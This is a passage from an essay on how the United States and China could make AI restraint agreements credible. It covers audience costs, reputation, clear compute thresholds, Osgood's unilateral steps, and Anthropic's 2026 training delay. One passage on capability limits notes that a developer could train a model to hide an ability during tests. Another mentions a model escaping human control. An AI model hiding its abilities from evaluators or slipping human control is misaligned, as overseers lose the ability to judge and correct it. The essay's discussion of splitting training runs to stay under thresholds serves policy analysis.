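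Weiss and Allan Dafoe tested Chinese opinion more directly in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019), using scenarios about territorial disputes. Chinese respondents disapproved more of inaction if the government had explicitly threatened force, so something like an audience cost exists in China too. But they approved of vague threats that the government never carried out. They also approved more of restraint when the government said it would lead to success later. Beijing could probably use this argument to defend an AI limit at home, but it might alarm Washington by suggesting that China was only waiting for a better moment.

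These experiments concern threats against foreign countries, so they do not show that Chinese citizens would punish their government for secretly training a more powerful model.

### Which policy the public would reward

American opinion favours caution in principle. Polling by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, found that 64 percent of Americans oppose developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) cites this polling and says that a Reuters/Ipsos poll supports the result.

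In a 2025 Gallup survey, about four in five Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development. A similar share thought it important that the United States have more advanced AI than other countries. Both preferences are compatible with an agreement that China keeps. But if voters came to believe that China was cheating, their desire for the lead could quickly make racing popular.

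The Chinese public appears more enthusiastic about AI than the American public. In a 2024 Ipsos survey cited in Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, 83 percent of Chinese respondents and 39 percent of Americans said that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks. The Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the country's population, and a person can like AI products while wanting limits on the most dangerous systems. Still, if opinion matters in both countries, abandoning restraint would probably hurt an American leader more politically than a Chinese one. That would help Beijing trust Washington but give Washington no similar assurance.

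### Promises that the next president can undo

American voters can punish a leader who breaks an agreement, but they can also elect one who never supported it. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Presidents often avoid this requirement by making executive agreements or political commitments, which a successor can usually end alone.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was a commitment of this kind. Before it was completed, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". President Trump left the deal in 2018, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. Leaving kept a campaign promise to his supporters, so the audience cost would have come from staying in the deal.

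American AI policy has been just as easy to reverse. Trump revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. Ratifying an agreement would offer only partial protection, since George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty without a Senate vote. Congress could write an AI limit into law. A later president could not repeal that law alone but might enforce it weakly.

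The reputational damage from leaving the Iran deal is hard to measure. North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, met Trump in Singapore a month later, so the withdrawal did not stop another adversary from negotiating. But Kim gave up little there, and Guzman's model suggests that a poor reputation can worsen the terms a country is offered even when others still agree to meet. If others already expect American policy to change, another reversal does little further harm to the country's reputation, but they will offer less for its promises from the start. Beijing might suspend a training programme in exchange for an American promise that could lapse in January 2029, but it would be unwise to destroy chips for the same promise.

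An open withdrawal is less dangerous than secret cheating, because it gives the other side warning. China's one-party system offers more continuity than the US system, but its policies can also change suddenly. Beijing abandoned its zero-Covid policy within weeks in late 2022, after defending it for almost three years.

### If AI makes later dealings irrelevant

Guzman points out that a good reputation is worth most to a state that expects many future deals. A government that expected AI to give it lasting dominance might see little use for a good reputation. In the earlier example, a breach put other deals worth 1.2 at risk. If the cheater thought there was a 60 percent chance that AI would make those deals irrelevant, its expected loss from them would fall to about 0.5. The detection rate needed to deter it would rise from 35 to 46 percent, even if it expected the one-period suspension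 to hurt as much as before.

The suspension would probably also deter it less, just as punishments deter less before a known last round, and audience costs would weaken in the same way. A president who had secured permanent American dominance would have little to fear from voters angry about a broken promise. But leaders who accepted Fearon's argument about nuclear deterrence would expect to need trading partners and arms agreements even after winning, so concern for reputation would still restrain them somewhat.

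The prospect of a decisive breakthrough also makes earlier compliance harder to interpret. Downs and Jones describe a model by the economist Joel Sobel in which a player cooperates while the stakes are low, then exploits the trust it has earned when they are high. Washington or Beijing could likewise keep several AI limits that require little sacrifice for years, then break the one that blocks a decisive advance. Those years of compliance would be weak evidence of good faith, since a state planning to cheat would have complied as well. Compliance that required a real sacrifice would be stronger evidence, such as the leader observing a pause when it could have extended its lead.

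## Clear limits that both sides can recognise

Retaliation, reputation and political damage at home can deter cheating only if people can tell when a state has cheated. With no court to settle doubtful cases, an agreement needs limits that both governments interpret the same way.

### How vague limits weaken deterrence

Suppose Washington and Beijing agree not to train "dangerous" models, and each can see everything the other does. They could still disagree about which models are dangerous. Suppose each government would condemn only 45 percent of the other's real breaches, and would also condemn it in 15 percent of the periods in which it complied. These rates would replace the detection and false-alarm rates in the earlier formulas. With a δ of 0.9 and a two-period suspension as the punishment, a cheater in the running example would gain 0.7 and expect to lose only about 0.61, so cheating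 would be worthwhile despite perfect inspections. If the limit were clear enough that each side condemned every breach and nothing else, the expected loss would rise to about 2.6.

A clear limit also makes an open breach common knowledge: each side knows about it, knows that the other knows, and so on. If Washington does something that might be a breach and Beijing stays silent, Washington can't tell whether Beijing missed it, accepted it or was afraid to respond. If Washington openly crosses a line that both recognise, it could take Beijing's silence as a sign that Beijing would tolerate the next breach too. Beijing therefore has more reason to respond, and Washington, expecting a response, has less reason to cross the line. Washington would also recognise the response as an answer to its own breach, which makes a feud less likely.

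The ABM Treaty's rule on radars was only partly clear because it depended in part on a radar's purpose, and limits of that kind invite excuses. Satellites could show where a radar stood and which way it faced, but the two governments had also agreed to exempt radars for tracking objects in space, and Moscow used this exemption to excuse its radar at Krasnoyarsk.

### Why "none" is easier to agree on than "some"

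In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Such a choice is called a focal point, a solution that two people converge on because it stands out to both of them.

Enemies in a war often have to find limits without discussing them. Britain and Germany both had large stocks of poison gas in the Second World War, but neither used it against the other on the battlefield. Schelling pointed out that they could have followed many other rules, such as using gas only against soldiers, only in defence or only after a warning, and some of these might have suited both sides better. But "no gas" was the only rule simple enough to need no discussion. Neither side could have guessed which alternative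 the other had in mind, and a failed first attempt might have ended all restraint.

Schelling applied the same reasoning to nuclear weapons. By the early 1960s the United States had a nuclear warhead with a yield of about 20 tons of TNT, only a few times that of the largest conventional bombs of the Second World War. A rule against using large nuclear weapons would have required agreement on what "large" meant, and a state that used a small one could always have used a slightly bigger one next. A rule against using any nuclear weapon sets an obvious limit, even though the physical effects of a small nuclear weapon and a large conventional bomb may be similar.

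Rivers and borders can also serve as clear limits. In the Korean War, American aircraft generally stayed south of the Yalu River, which separates North Korea from China, while China left American bases in Japan alone. The Yalu limit favoured China, since it gave China a safe area from which to supply its troops, but it lasted because it was unmistakable and any line further north would have looked arbitrary.

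The same war shows that a limit can fail even when both sides know where it is, if they disagree about what crossing it means. In October 1950 Zhou Enlai, China's premier, warned through the Indian ambassador that China would intervene if American troops crossed the 38th parallel, the old border between the two Koreas. Washington thought the warning was a bluff and sent its troops across, and China entered the war.

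### Candidate limits for AI

The table rates seven possible limits on AI. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Limit | Can the other side see a breach? | Would both sides read it the same way? | How fast does it erode? | Safety value if kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | With access to data centres | Yes, given detailed counting rules | Fast | High at first |
| Total number of chips | Mostly | Mostly | Fast | Moderate |
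| Tested capability | Only with access to the model | Often not | Slowly | High |
| Automated AI research | Hardly | No | Fast | Very high |
| All new training | With access to data centres | Mostly | Slowly | Very high |
| Human control of nuclear use | No | Mostly | Slowly | Low until a crisis |
| Human control of other military decisions | No | No | Fast | Uncertain |

### A numerical limit on training

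The most fully developed proposal for a compute threshold comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation whose researchers expect superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted an agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It sorts training runs into three tiers:

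| Total operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² | Allowed without either |

The draft's upper threshold is low enough that it would have banned the training runs of two existing models. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, took about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues prefer a low threshold because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities, and they think setting it too high would be a much worse mistake than setting it too low.

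The draft also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or chips of equal power, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, as in the earlier estimates, 16 of them would reach the lower threshold in 18 days and the upper one in about five years. The chip limit therefore backs up the training limit, because a group of chips small enough to escape monitoring could not break the ban quickly.

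Nothing in the technology makes 10²⁴ operations a natural limit. Powers of ten stand out, but there are several to choose from, and the European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ to decide which general-purpose models face stricter rules. The two governments would probably have to bargain over the number, but once they had signed, it would stand out because they had agreed on it.

### How a fixed number wears down

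Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. The table shows what would happen to a fixed threshold of 10²⁴ operations if the compute needed for a given capability halved every eight months. The last column gives how long 16 unmonitored H100s would need to match the most capable model allowed at the start.

| Months after signing | A run at the threshold matches an original run of | Threshold needed to hold capability constant | Time for 16 H100s |
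|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁴ | 1 × 10²⁴ | 5 years |
| 8 | 2 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²³ | 2.5 years |
| 16 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²³ | 15 months |
| 24 | 8 × 10²⁴ | 1.25 × 10²³ | 7 months |

If the limit stayed unchanged, after two years developers could legally train models that would have needed eight times as much compute when the two governments signed. A developer could legally match DeepSeek-R1 after 16 months and gpt-oss-120B after about 19. After four and a half years, even an unmonitored run below 10²² operations could match the most capable model the ban originally allowed.

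The example is slightly optimistic. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed falls to a third each year, which makes the factor nine after two years instead of eight. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 by the same estimate, or about two years of ordinary progress. After a jump like that, the two governments would have little warning that their limit had stopped working.

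A developer could also stay under the limit by splitting a large training run into smaller ones. A hundred runs of just under 10²² operations add up to almost 10²⁴, and none would need approval. If each run continued training the model from the previous one, the final model might be nearly as capable as one from a single large run. The chip limit could be avoided in the same way. A hundred sites with 16 H100s each would all look legal, but if their operators could link them efficiently, together they could reach 10²⁴ operations in 18 days.

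Counting rules can close part of this gap. The European Union's AI Act counts all the computation that goes into a model, including later fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. If a US-China agreement did the same, the hundred runs would count as one. But an inspector would then need a model's whole history, which may involve several companies and countries, instead of the record of one run in one data centre.

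### Revising the number

The MIRI draft lets the coalition change the thresholds after the agreement takes effect. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement. Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say in changes so that the agreement can adapt quickly. But they mainly address erosion of the thresholds by slowing it. The draft bans research that would make frontier AI more capable, and inspectors would check that runs between the two thresholds use only approved methods. An unfamiliar algorithm in one of these runs would be evidence of forbidden research.

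Each revision would reopen negotiations. In the example, the limit has to fall by seven-eighths in two years to stay equally strict. The state with better algorithms gets more from every permitted operation, so it gains most from an outdated limit and has a reason to delay. If it could block changes, the limit might fall too late or not at all.

Negotiators could instead fix a schedule at the start, such as halving the threshold every eight months unless both sides agree otherwise. If talks stalled, the stricter limit would then take effect. Each date would still have one clear limit, but the schedule would be too strict if research slowed and too lax after a discovery like the transformer.

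### Chips, tests, automated research and a complete halt

A cap on the total number of chips would be easier to inspect, because inspectors can count chips without knowing what each is doing. Dividing the chips among many sites would not change the total. But chips differ, so the two governments would have to agree on how to convert between types of chip, and a new design might be much better for training than its official rating implied. Better algorithms would also weaken the cap as fast as they weaken a training threshold. And because the same chips train AI models and serve customers, a cap strict enough to stop dangerous training would restrict a great deal of harmless business. The obvious limit would be a freeze at present levels, which would preserve whatever lead one side already had.

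A limit on tested capability comes closest to targeting the danger itself. The two governments could agree, for instance, that nobody may build a model that can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. Better algorithms would not weaken this limit, since it applies however little compute the model took. But capability is hard to measure reliably. A model's score depends on its tools, the time it gets and the testers' skill, so Washington and Beijing could test the same model and reach opposite conclusions. A developer could also train a model to hide an ability during tests.

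Timing is an even greater problem, because nobody can test a model before it exists. The first proof of a breach would be a finished dangerous model. Scher and colleagues argue that the field has no reliable way to predict when dangerous abilities will appear, so they want the limit to apply well before that point. A compute threshold can apply that early because a developer knows roughly how large a training run will be before starting it.

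Automated AI research is probably the hardest of these activities to limit clearly. "No gas" worked partly because neither side had begun to use gas. Scher and colleagues note that by 2025 some large technology companies already said AI was writing a substantial fraction of their code, so a ban on all AI assistance would stop ordinary work. Any narrower rule would have to separate a program that corrects an engineer's code from one that chooses and runs its own experiments, and many systems fall in between. A company could move from the first to the second in small steps, none of which would stand out as a breach.

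A complete halt on new training would be the nearest equivalent to "no gas". Inspectors would have to establish only whether a data centre was training a model, not how much computation it had used. Even this limit would not be perfectly clear, because banks, hospitals and carmakers constantly train small models. The MIRI draft allows such work, with explicit exceptions for uses like self-driving cars, so it does not propose a complete halt.

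A halt would require the most from both governments, so it would need the strongest enforcement. It would also leave existing models in use. Scher and colleagues warn that if developers have already trained a system that can cause a catastrophe or do much of the work of AI research, an agreement must restrict its use as well as new training, which would require more intrusive inspections. Models have advanced considerably since they wrote, so developers may have trained such a system before any agreement is reached.

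### What the two governments have said about human control

The two governments have come closest to agreeing on a limit for AI in military decisions. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and called for developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’* (2024) reports that China's official summary repeated the nuclear point. In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said it was the first time the two countries had made such a statement.

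This is a fairly clear line because it covers one kind of weapon and one kind of decision, but it leaves out the steps before that decision. An AI system could interpret the warning data, estimate the chance of an attack and recommend a response. A president with a few minutes to choose might simply accept the recommendation, and both governments could still call that human control.

Neither government can check the other's compliance with the Biden-Xi statement against giving AI control of nuclear weapons. Nuclear command systems are among the best-kept secrets of any state, and engineers could change the software after an inspection. A breach might become visible only during a war. The statement probably holds because neither government wants to break it. Sullivan said it did not arise from fear that either country was about to give AI control of its nuclear weapons, according to Free Malaysia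 Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). The statement could matter more later, if faster weapons made automatic retaliation tempting.

Even specialists have read more into the 2024 statement than the American text supports. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) describes it as a signed agreement that only a human could launch a nuclear strike. The White House readout mentions no signature, and it says the leaders affirmed the need for human control, which is a weaker commitment than accepting a prohibition.

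The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen in November 2026 is broader but less clear. Scott Bessent described it in three ways in one interview, according to AsiaOne: "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

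These limits prohibit different things. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down an incoming missile would break the first but probably not the others. If a general ordered an attack and drones then chose their own targets, the attack would satisfy the third and might break the first. "Involved" is weaker than "control", because an officer who approves a hundred targets in a minute is involved in each decision without really making it. An outside observer could not tell from a strike how much time the officer took.

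Beijing has described its position in different terms. Xi's call in Shenzhen to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" did not, in Xinhua's account, mention military decisions. A month earlier, Foreign Minister Wang Yi had said much the same about AI development in general, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). China's published wording covers all of AI but names no act that would violate it. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

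The two governments have even given different accounts of what to call the technology. After the September summit, the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American choice. In a treaty, this difference could leave one side thinking that a rule covered every AI system and the other thinking that it covered only the most advanced.

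### When the clearest limit misses the danger

Governments may agree on a limit because it is clear, even if it does little for safety. Requiring human control of nuclear weapons is sensible, but it would not stop a company from training a model that escapes human control. Werbach expects neither country to give up dangerous uses of AI that have military or intelligence value, such as finding unknown software flaws for cyberattacks.

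A clear limit can also push competition into areas it doesn't cover. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships but allowed any number of smaller warships of up to 10,000 tons, with guns of up to eight inches. The naval powers soon began building cruisers at those limits. A cap on training compute could similarly lead companies to work harder on better algorithms, or on models that improve their answers by computing for longer after training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the second approach could weaken their agreement, and that future discoveries could weaken it further.

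Their ban on research is meant to prevent this, but it is much harder to define than a number of operations. Mathematicians, chip designers and safety researchers all produce ideas that could make AI more capable. Washington and Beijing could agree on what 10²⁴ operations means and still disagree about whether a published paper broke the agreement. If that disagreement led them to abandon the ban, the training limit would begin to weaken at the rate shown in the table.

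The best defence of a simple numerical limit is that negotiators can set it far below the level they fear. If a dangerous model now needed 10²⁷ operations, a limit of 10²⁴ would leave a thousandfold margin. With the compute requirement halving every eight months, that margin would last between six and seven years, even if nobody revised the limit or restricted research. But a lower limit also forbids a larger number of useful models, which makes it harder to enforce. Governments would also have to guess the size of the margin. If a dangerous model needed only 10²⁵ operations, the margin would last little more than two years.

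## Starting restraint with unilateral steps

Two governments could agree on exactly what a limit means and still each wait for the other to follow it first. In the coordination game with T at 2.2, each must be more than 57 percent confident that the other will hold back, and promises cannot provide that confidence. But one side could hold back a little without waiting for an agreement and see how the other responds.

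### Osgood's rules

The American psychologist Charles Osgood worked out this idea in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called the strategy graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. Osgood saw the arms race as a series of small increases, each of which provoked another, and thought that small reductions might provoke each other in the same way. His main rules were these:

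1. Announce the step in advance, as part of a general plan to reduce tension, so that the other side does not take it for an accident or a trick.
2. Carry it out on schedule, even if the other side has promised nothing.
3. Invite a reply without demanding a particular one. The other government can then choose a concession that suits it and avoid seeming to give in.
4. Keep the ability to retaliate. Osgood ruled out any step that would leave the United States unable to answer a nuclear attack. If the other side exploited a step, Washington should resist that particular move and then return to the plan.
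5. Choose steps that the other side can check.
6. Take larger steps if the other side responds, and keep to small ones for a while if it does not.

GRIT is more forgiving than tit for tat. If two states that are already racing play tit for tat, each copies the other's last move and they race forever. A state following GRIT makes several conciliatory moves before it gets any reply.

### How costly a first step must be

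*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, explains when such a step should change the other side's mind. In Kydd's model, each state knows its own intentions but not the other's. A good-faith state prefers mutual restraint to exploiting a restrained partner, and a bad-faith state has the opposite preference. In the running example, T is 2.2 for the good-faith state and 3.2 for the bad-faith one. The states play a first round for part of what is at stake and a second round for the rest.

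Suppose that good-faith states hold back in the first round, and do so again in the second only if both held back in the first. A bad-faith state could imitate them in the first round and then exploit a trusting partner in the second. Imitating them would mean giving up 0.7 times the first round's share of the stakes if its partner held back, or 0.4 times that share if its partner raced. Exploiting its partner would gain it 2.2 times the remaining share. If the first round covers very little, a bad-faith state gives up little by imitating and can gain much more later, so first-round restraint is not evidence of good faith. A bad-faith state would rather race at once if the first round covers a lot, but a good-faith state also risks more in a large first round because its partner may race.

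| Chance that the other side is in good faith | Smallest first step that a bad-faith state would not imitate | Largest first step that a good-faith state would risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% of the stakes | 31% |
| 20% | 49% | 54% |
| 30% | 57% | 70% |
| 50% | 67% | 94% |

If each side thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the other is in good faith, a step large enough to be convincing is too dangerous to take. With these payoffs, the chance must be at least 14 percent for a convincing step to be safe enough. To hold back completely from the start, each side would need to put the chance at 57 percent.

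The steps in the table are large for a strategy that recommends starting small, but better monitoring would allow smaller ones. If a state could detect and respond to exploitation halfway through the second round, the smallest convincing step at 20 percent trust would fall from 49 to 32 percent of the stakes.

### Announced cooperation in the laboratory

The social psychologist Svenn Lindskold tested Osgood's rules in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly with students playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The students generally cooperated more when a simulated partner announced that it would cooperate and then did so than when it cooperated as often without saying so, or when it played tit for tat.

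This supports the rules about announcing a step and carrying it out. It is weaker evidence that rivals will believe an announcement, because the simulated partner always did what it had announced, and a student who trusted it wrongly would have lost very little.

### Kennedy's speech and the test ban

On 10 June 1963, President John F. Kennedy said at American University in Washington that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and Moscow soon stopped jamming Voice of America broadcasts. Nikita Khrushchev welcomed the speech and said that the Soviet Union had stopped producing strategic bombers. On 20 June the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, and on 5 August they and Britain signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground.

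In *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated these months as a trial of GRIT. He argued that each gesture had brought a reply, and that tension fell before the two sides settled anything important. He accepted that most of the gestures were symbolic.

Critics have other explanations for the thaw. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments eight months earlier, and Moscow was quarrelling openly with China. Negotiators had been discussing a test ban for years, and Khrushchev had agreed to new talks in Moscow shortly before Kennedy spoke. Both governments also gave up little in their concessions. The United States had finished its latest series of atmospheric tests in November 1962, and missiles were making bombers less important. The speech probably helped two governments reach a deal they already wanted. That is useful, but much easier than winning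 over a hostile government.

### The moratorium that Washington did not match

Mikhail Gorbachev followed most of Osgood's rules in 1985. In July he announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join. He extended the moratorium several times. In 1986 the Soviet government let a private group of American scientists place seismometers near its main test site in Kazakhstan, so that outsiders could check whether testing had stopped.

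The United States carried out more than twenty tests in that period. The Reagan administration said that the Soviet Union had just completed a busy series of its own, that a ban would be hard to verify and that American weapons still needed testing. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

Washington could dismiss the moratorium as weak evidence of Soviet intentions because Moscow could end it at any time. But a more convincing signal might also have failed, because reassurance helps only when distrust is the obstacle to restraint, and the administration wanted to keep testing regardless of Soviet intentions.

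Gorbachev's later steps were harder to dismiss. In December 1988 he told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw 5,000 tanks from its allies' territory in Eastern Europe. A government that planned to attack Western Europe would have wanted to keep those tanks there. Kydd argues that military sacrifices like this one persuaded Western leaders that Soviet aims had changed.

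### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

The most successful exchange of unilateral steps took place after the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991. On 27 September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and destroy them, about 2,150 warheads. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its bombers and 450 older long-range missiles off alert. Bush invited the Soviet Union to take similar steps.

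Gorbachev replied eight days later, promising to destroy Soviet nuclear artillery shells, mines and short-range missile warheads, to remove tactical weapons from ships and to take 503 long-range missiles off alert. He also went beyond Bush's proposals by announcing a one-year halt to nuclear tests. By one common estimate, the two sides took about 17,000 tactical weapons out of service. A treaty covering so many small weapons would probably have taken years to negotiate.

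Conditions were unusually favourable, though. Many of the American weapons had lost their purpose when the Warsaw Pact dissolved, and both governments feared losing control of Soviet warheads if the country broke apart. Neither government could inspect the other's withdrawals, and American officials later accused Russia of not completing them. The United States could tolerate that doubt because it still had thousands of long-range warheads.

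### Reciprocity over forty years

In *Three-Way Street* (1990), Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman examined whether conciliatory steps usually bring a reply, which single cases cannot show. They used records of events between the United States, the Soviet Union and China from 1948 to 1989, scored each event on a scale from hostile to cooperative, and estimated statistically how each country responded to the others' recent behaviour.

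Goldstein and Freeman found that the powers tended to answer cooperation with cooperation. They also found that much of what a government did continued its own earlier policy. A single gesture would therefore tend to fade, while a sustained series had a better chance, as Osgood had thought. But their records include many speeches and diplomatic visits as well as military decisions, and a government that returns a friendly speech might not match a cut in missiles.

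### First steps in AI

A first step on AI could range from publishing information to stopping work.

| First step | What the other side could learn | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety tests and incident reports | Which dangers the government takes seriously | Some tests also show rivals how to build the capability |
| Open one data centre to the other side's inspectors | Whether inspections could work | Inspectors may learn secrets |
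| Make all companies wait before using new models to build their successors | Whether the government will slow its own industry | Lost research time if the other side does not follow |
| Halt the largest training runs for a fixed period | Whether the government will put its lead at risk | A larger loss of the same kind |
| Ease a restriction on chip exports | Whether Washington will give up an advantage it values | Washington could not get the chips back |

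The American think tank IFP proposes several steps near the top of this table. It wants government and industry to build a fully verifiable data centre. It also wants the US-China dialogue to develop joint guidelines for rapid gains in AI capability and prepare ways to check them. Finally, it recommends tighter chip controls to give the United States more time and leverage. IFP chose measures that would require little sacrifice or bring clear benefits even if automated AI research turned out to be safe. That makes them easier for Washington to adopt, but in Kydd's model a step that requires little sacrifice is weak evidence of intentions. A verifiable data centre would still be worth building, because it would make later steps that require more sacrifice easier to check.

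Some cooperation that requires little of either country already exists outside government. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held twelve rounds of talks since 2019 and produced a shared glossary of AI terms, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. The essay argues that Washington should treat such exchanges as "intelligence, not concession". Shared terms would help each government understand the steps the other announces, but agreeing on definitions commits neither side to restraint.

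### Safety in parallel

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) doubts that the two governments can make binding agreements now, and proposes "AI safety in parallel" instead. Each country would make its own AI safer for reasons of national security, whatever the other did. They would meet to exchange testing methods and explain their rules. The United States could share more of its technical research, and China could share its four years of experience registering and testing models.

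Some tests reveal how to build the capability they measure, so Sheehan would share only methods that improve safety much more than capability. A technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable would be worth sharing even with an adversary.

The proposal does not require trust. If Chinese officials said they took a risk seriously, the Americans could not simply believe them, but they could soon find out whether the Chinese side had studied the problem by asking detailed questions. Sheehan wants the talks to build each side's confidence in the other's understanding, since neither can be sure of the other's intentions.

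In the game's terms, such talks could show each government how dangerous the other thinks a race would be. That would help because two governments that both fear a lone racer may still race if neither knows that the other shares the fear. However, steps that each country would take anyway are poor evidence that it would give up an advantage. Parallel safety work also might not slow either country down, and it could make both governments more comfortable with racing. Sheehan admits that the approach may not be enough.

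Sheehan also rules out bargaining, such as trading looser chip controls for Chinese safety measures, arguing that a government that adopted safety measures only as a concession would carry them out badly. That worry is reasonable for research, which depends on effort that is hard to observe. It applies less to a cap on training, because a government that stays under the cap has complied, even if reluctantly.

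### Anthropic's training delay

Companies have moved faster than governments. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's security and alignment, that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if necessary. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones.

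Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). On those figures, the delay gave up 12 to 23 percent of the lead over China. This probably overstates the loss, because smaller-scale research continued and will let the company recover some of the time, according to *Anthropic主动给AI踩刹车* (凤凰网, 2026). Anthropic's shares rose by more than 11 percent that day (方, 2026, *Anthropic推遲次代AI預訓練 自設14天冷卻期防失控*). Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster.

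As a signal to Beijing, the delay breaks several of Osgood's rules. Anthropic announced the delay after it had begun, and Beijing cannot verify it. Its length depends on Anthropic's progress, so a Chinese response would not lead to a larger step. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made a similar complaint about AI companies' earlier slowdowns, telling Fortune (2026) that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

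Amodei was mainly addressing other American companies and Congress. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that he aims to show by example that responsible practices are possible. Amodei's essay also supports three bills to tighten chip controls, so a reader in Beijing would find a small act of restraint next to a call for more pressure on China.

The larger problem is that Anthropic does not control American policy. Even if it stopped for a year, its American competitors could go on training. Beijing may infer from the delay that a leading developer is worried about its own next model, but it would learn almost nothing about what Washington would do. Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* that President Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI, wins".

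Beijing was already suspicious of Amodei. In his first essay on slowing AI, published on 12 September, he warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger and called for continued chip controls. The foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering", and the state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

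On 6 December Amodei wrote that the American industry should not pause alone. He called the chance that China would join a global pause "very low" but said "we should try". AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that he thought a slowdown was more likely if democracies constrained China with export controls while the Communist Party limited AI at home out of fear for its own power. Such a slowdown would result from pressure and self-interest, without an exchange of concessions.

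Two days later a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether China would agree to a coordinated slowdown. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, did not say yes or no, according to 张 (2026), *中方是否同意协同放缓AI发展步伐？*. She called for "genuine multilateralism" and for prompt measures to keep AI from "getting out of control", as quoted in The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). She offered no matching step, but the tone was milder than in September.

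A law could make the company's experiment a better signal. Amodei has asked Congress to make the whole industry wait 60 to 90 days before using new models to improve their successors. If Congress agreed and let outside auditors check compliance, Washington would be publicly restraining its own companies, as the CCTV commentary had demanded. It could then invite Beijing to respond with a step of its own choosing.

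### If the other side pockets the step

A rival may take advantage of the leader's restraint. Washington did so during Gorbachev's moratorium, and Bessent's claim that China will not pause implies that Beijing would do the same. This has happened to companies too. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had held back the first version of its model Claude for about six months. OpenAI released ChatGPT during that time and became the market leader.

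The same fear exists in China. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in September that other companies' models would advance anyway if he slowed his own work. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) also quotes him as saying that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI widely.

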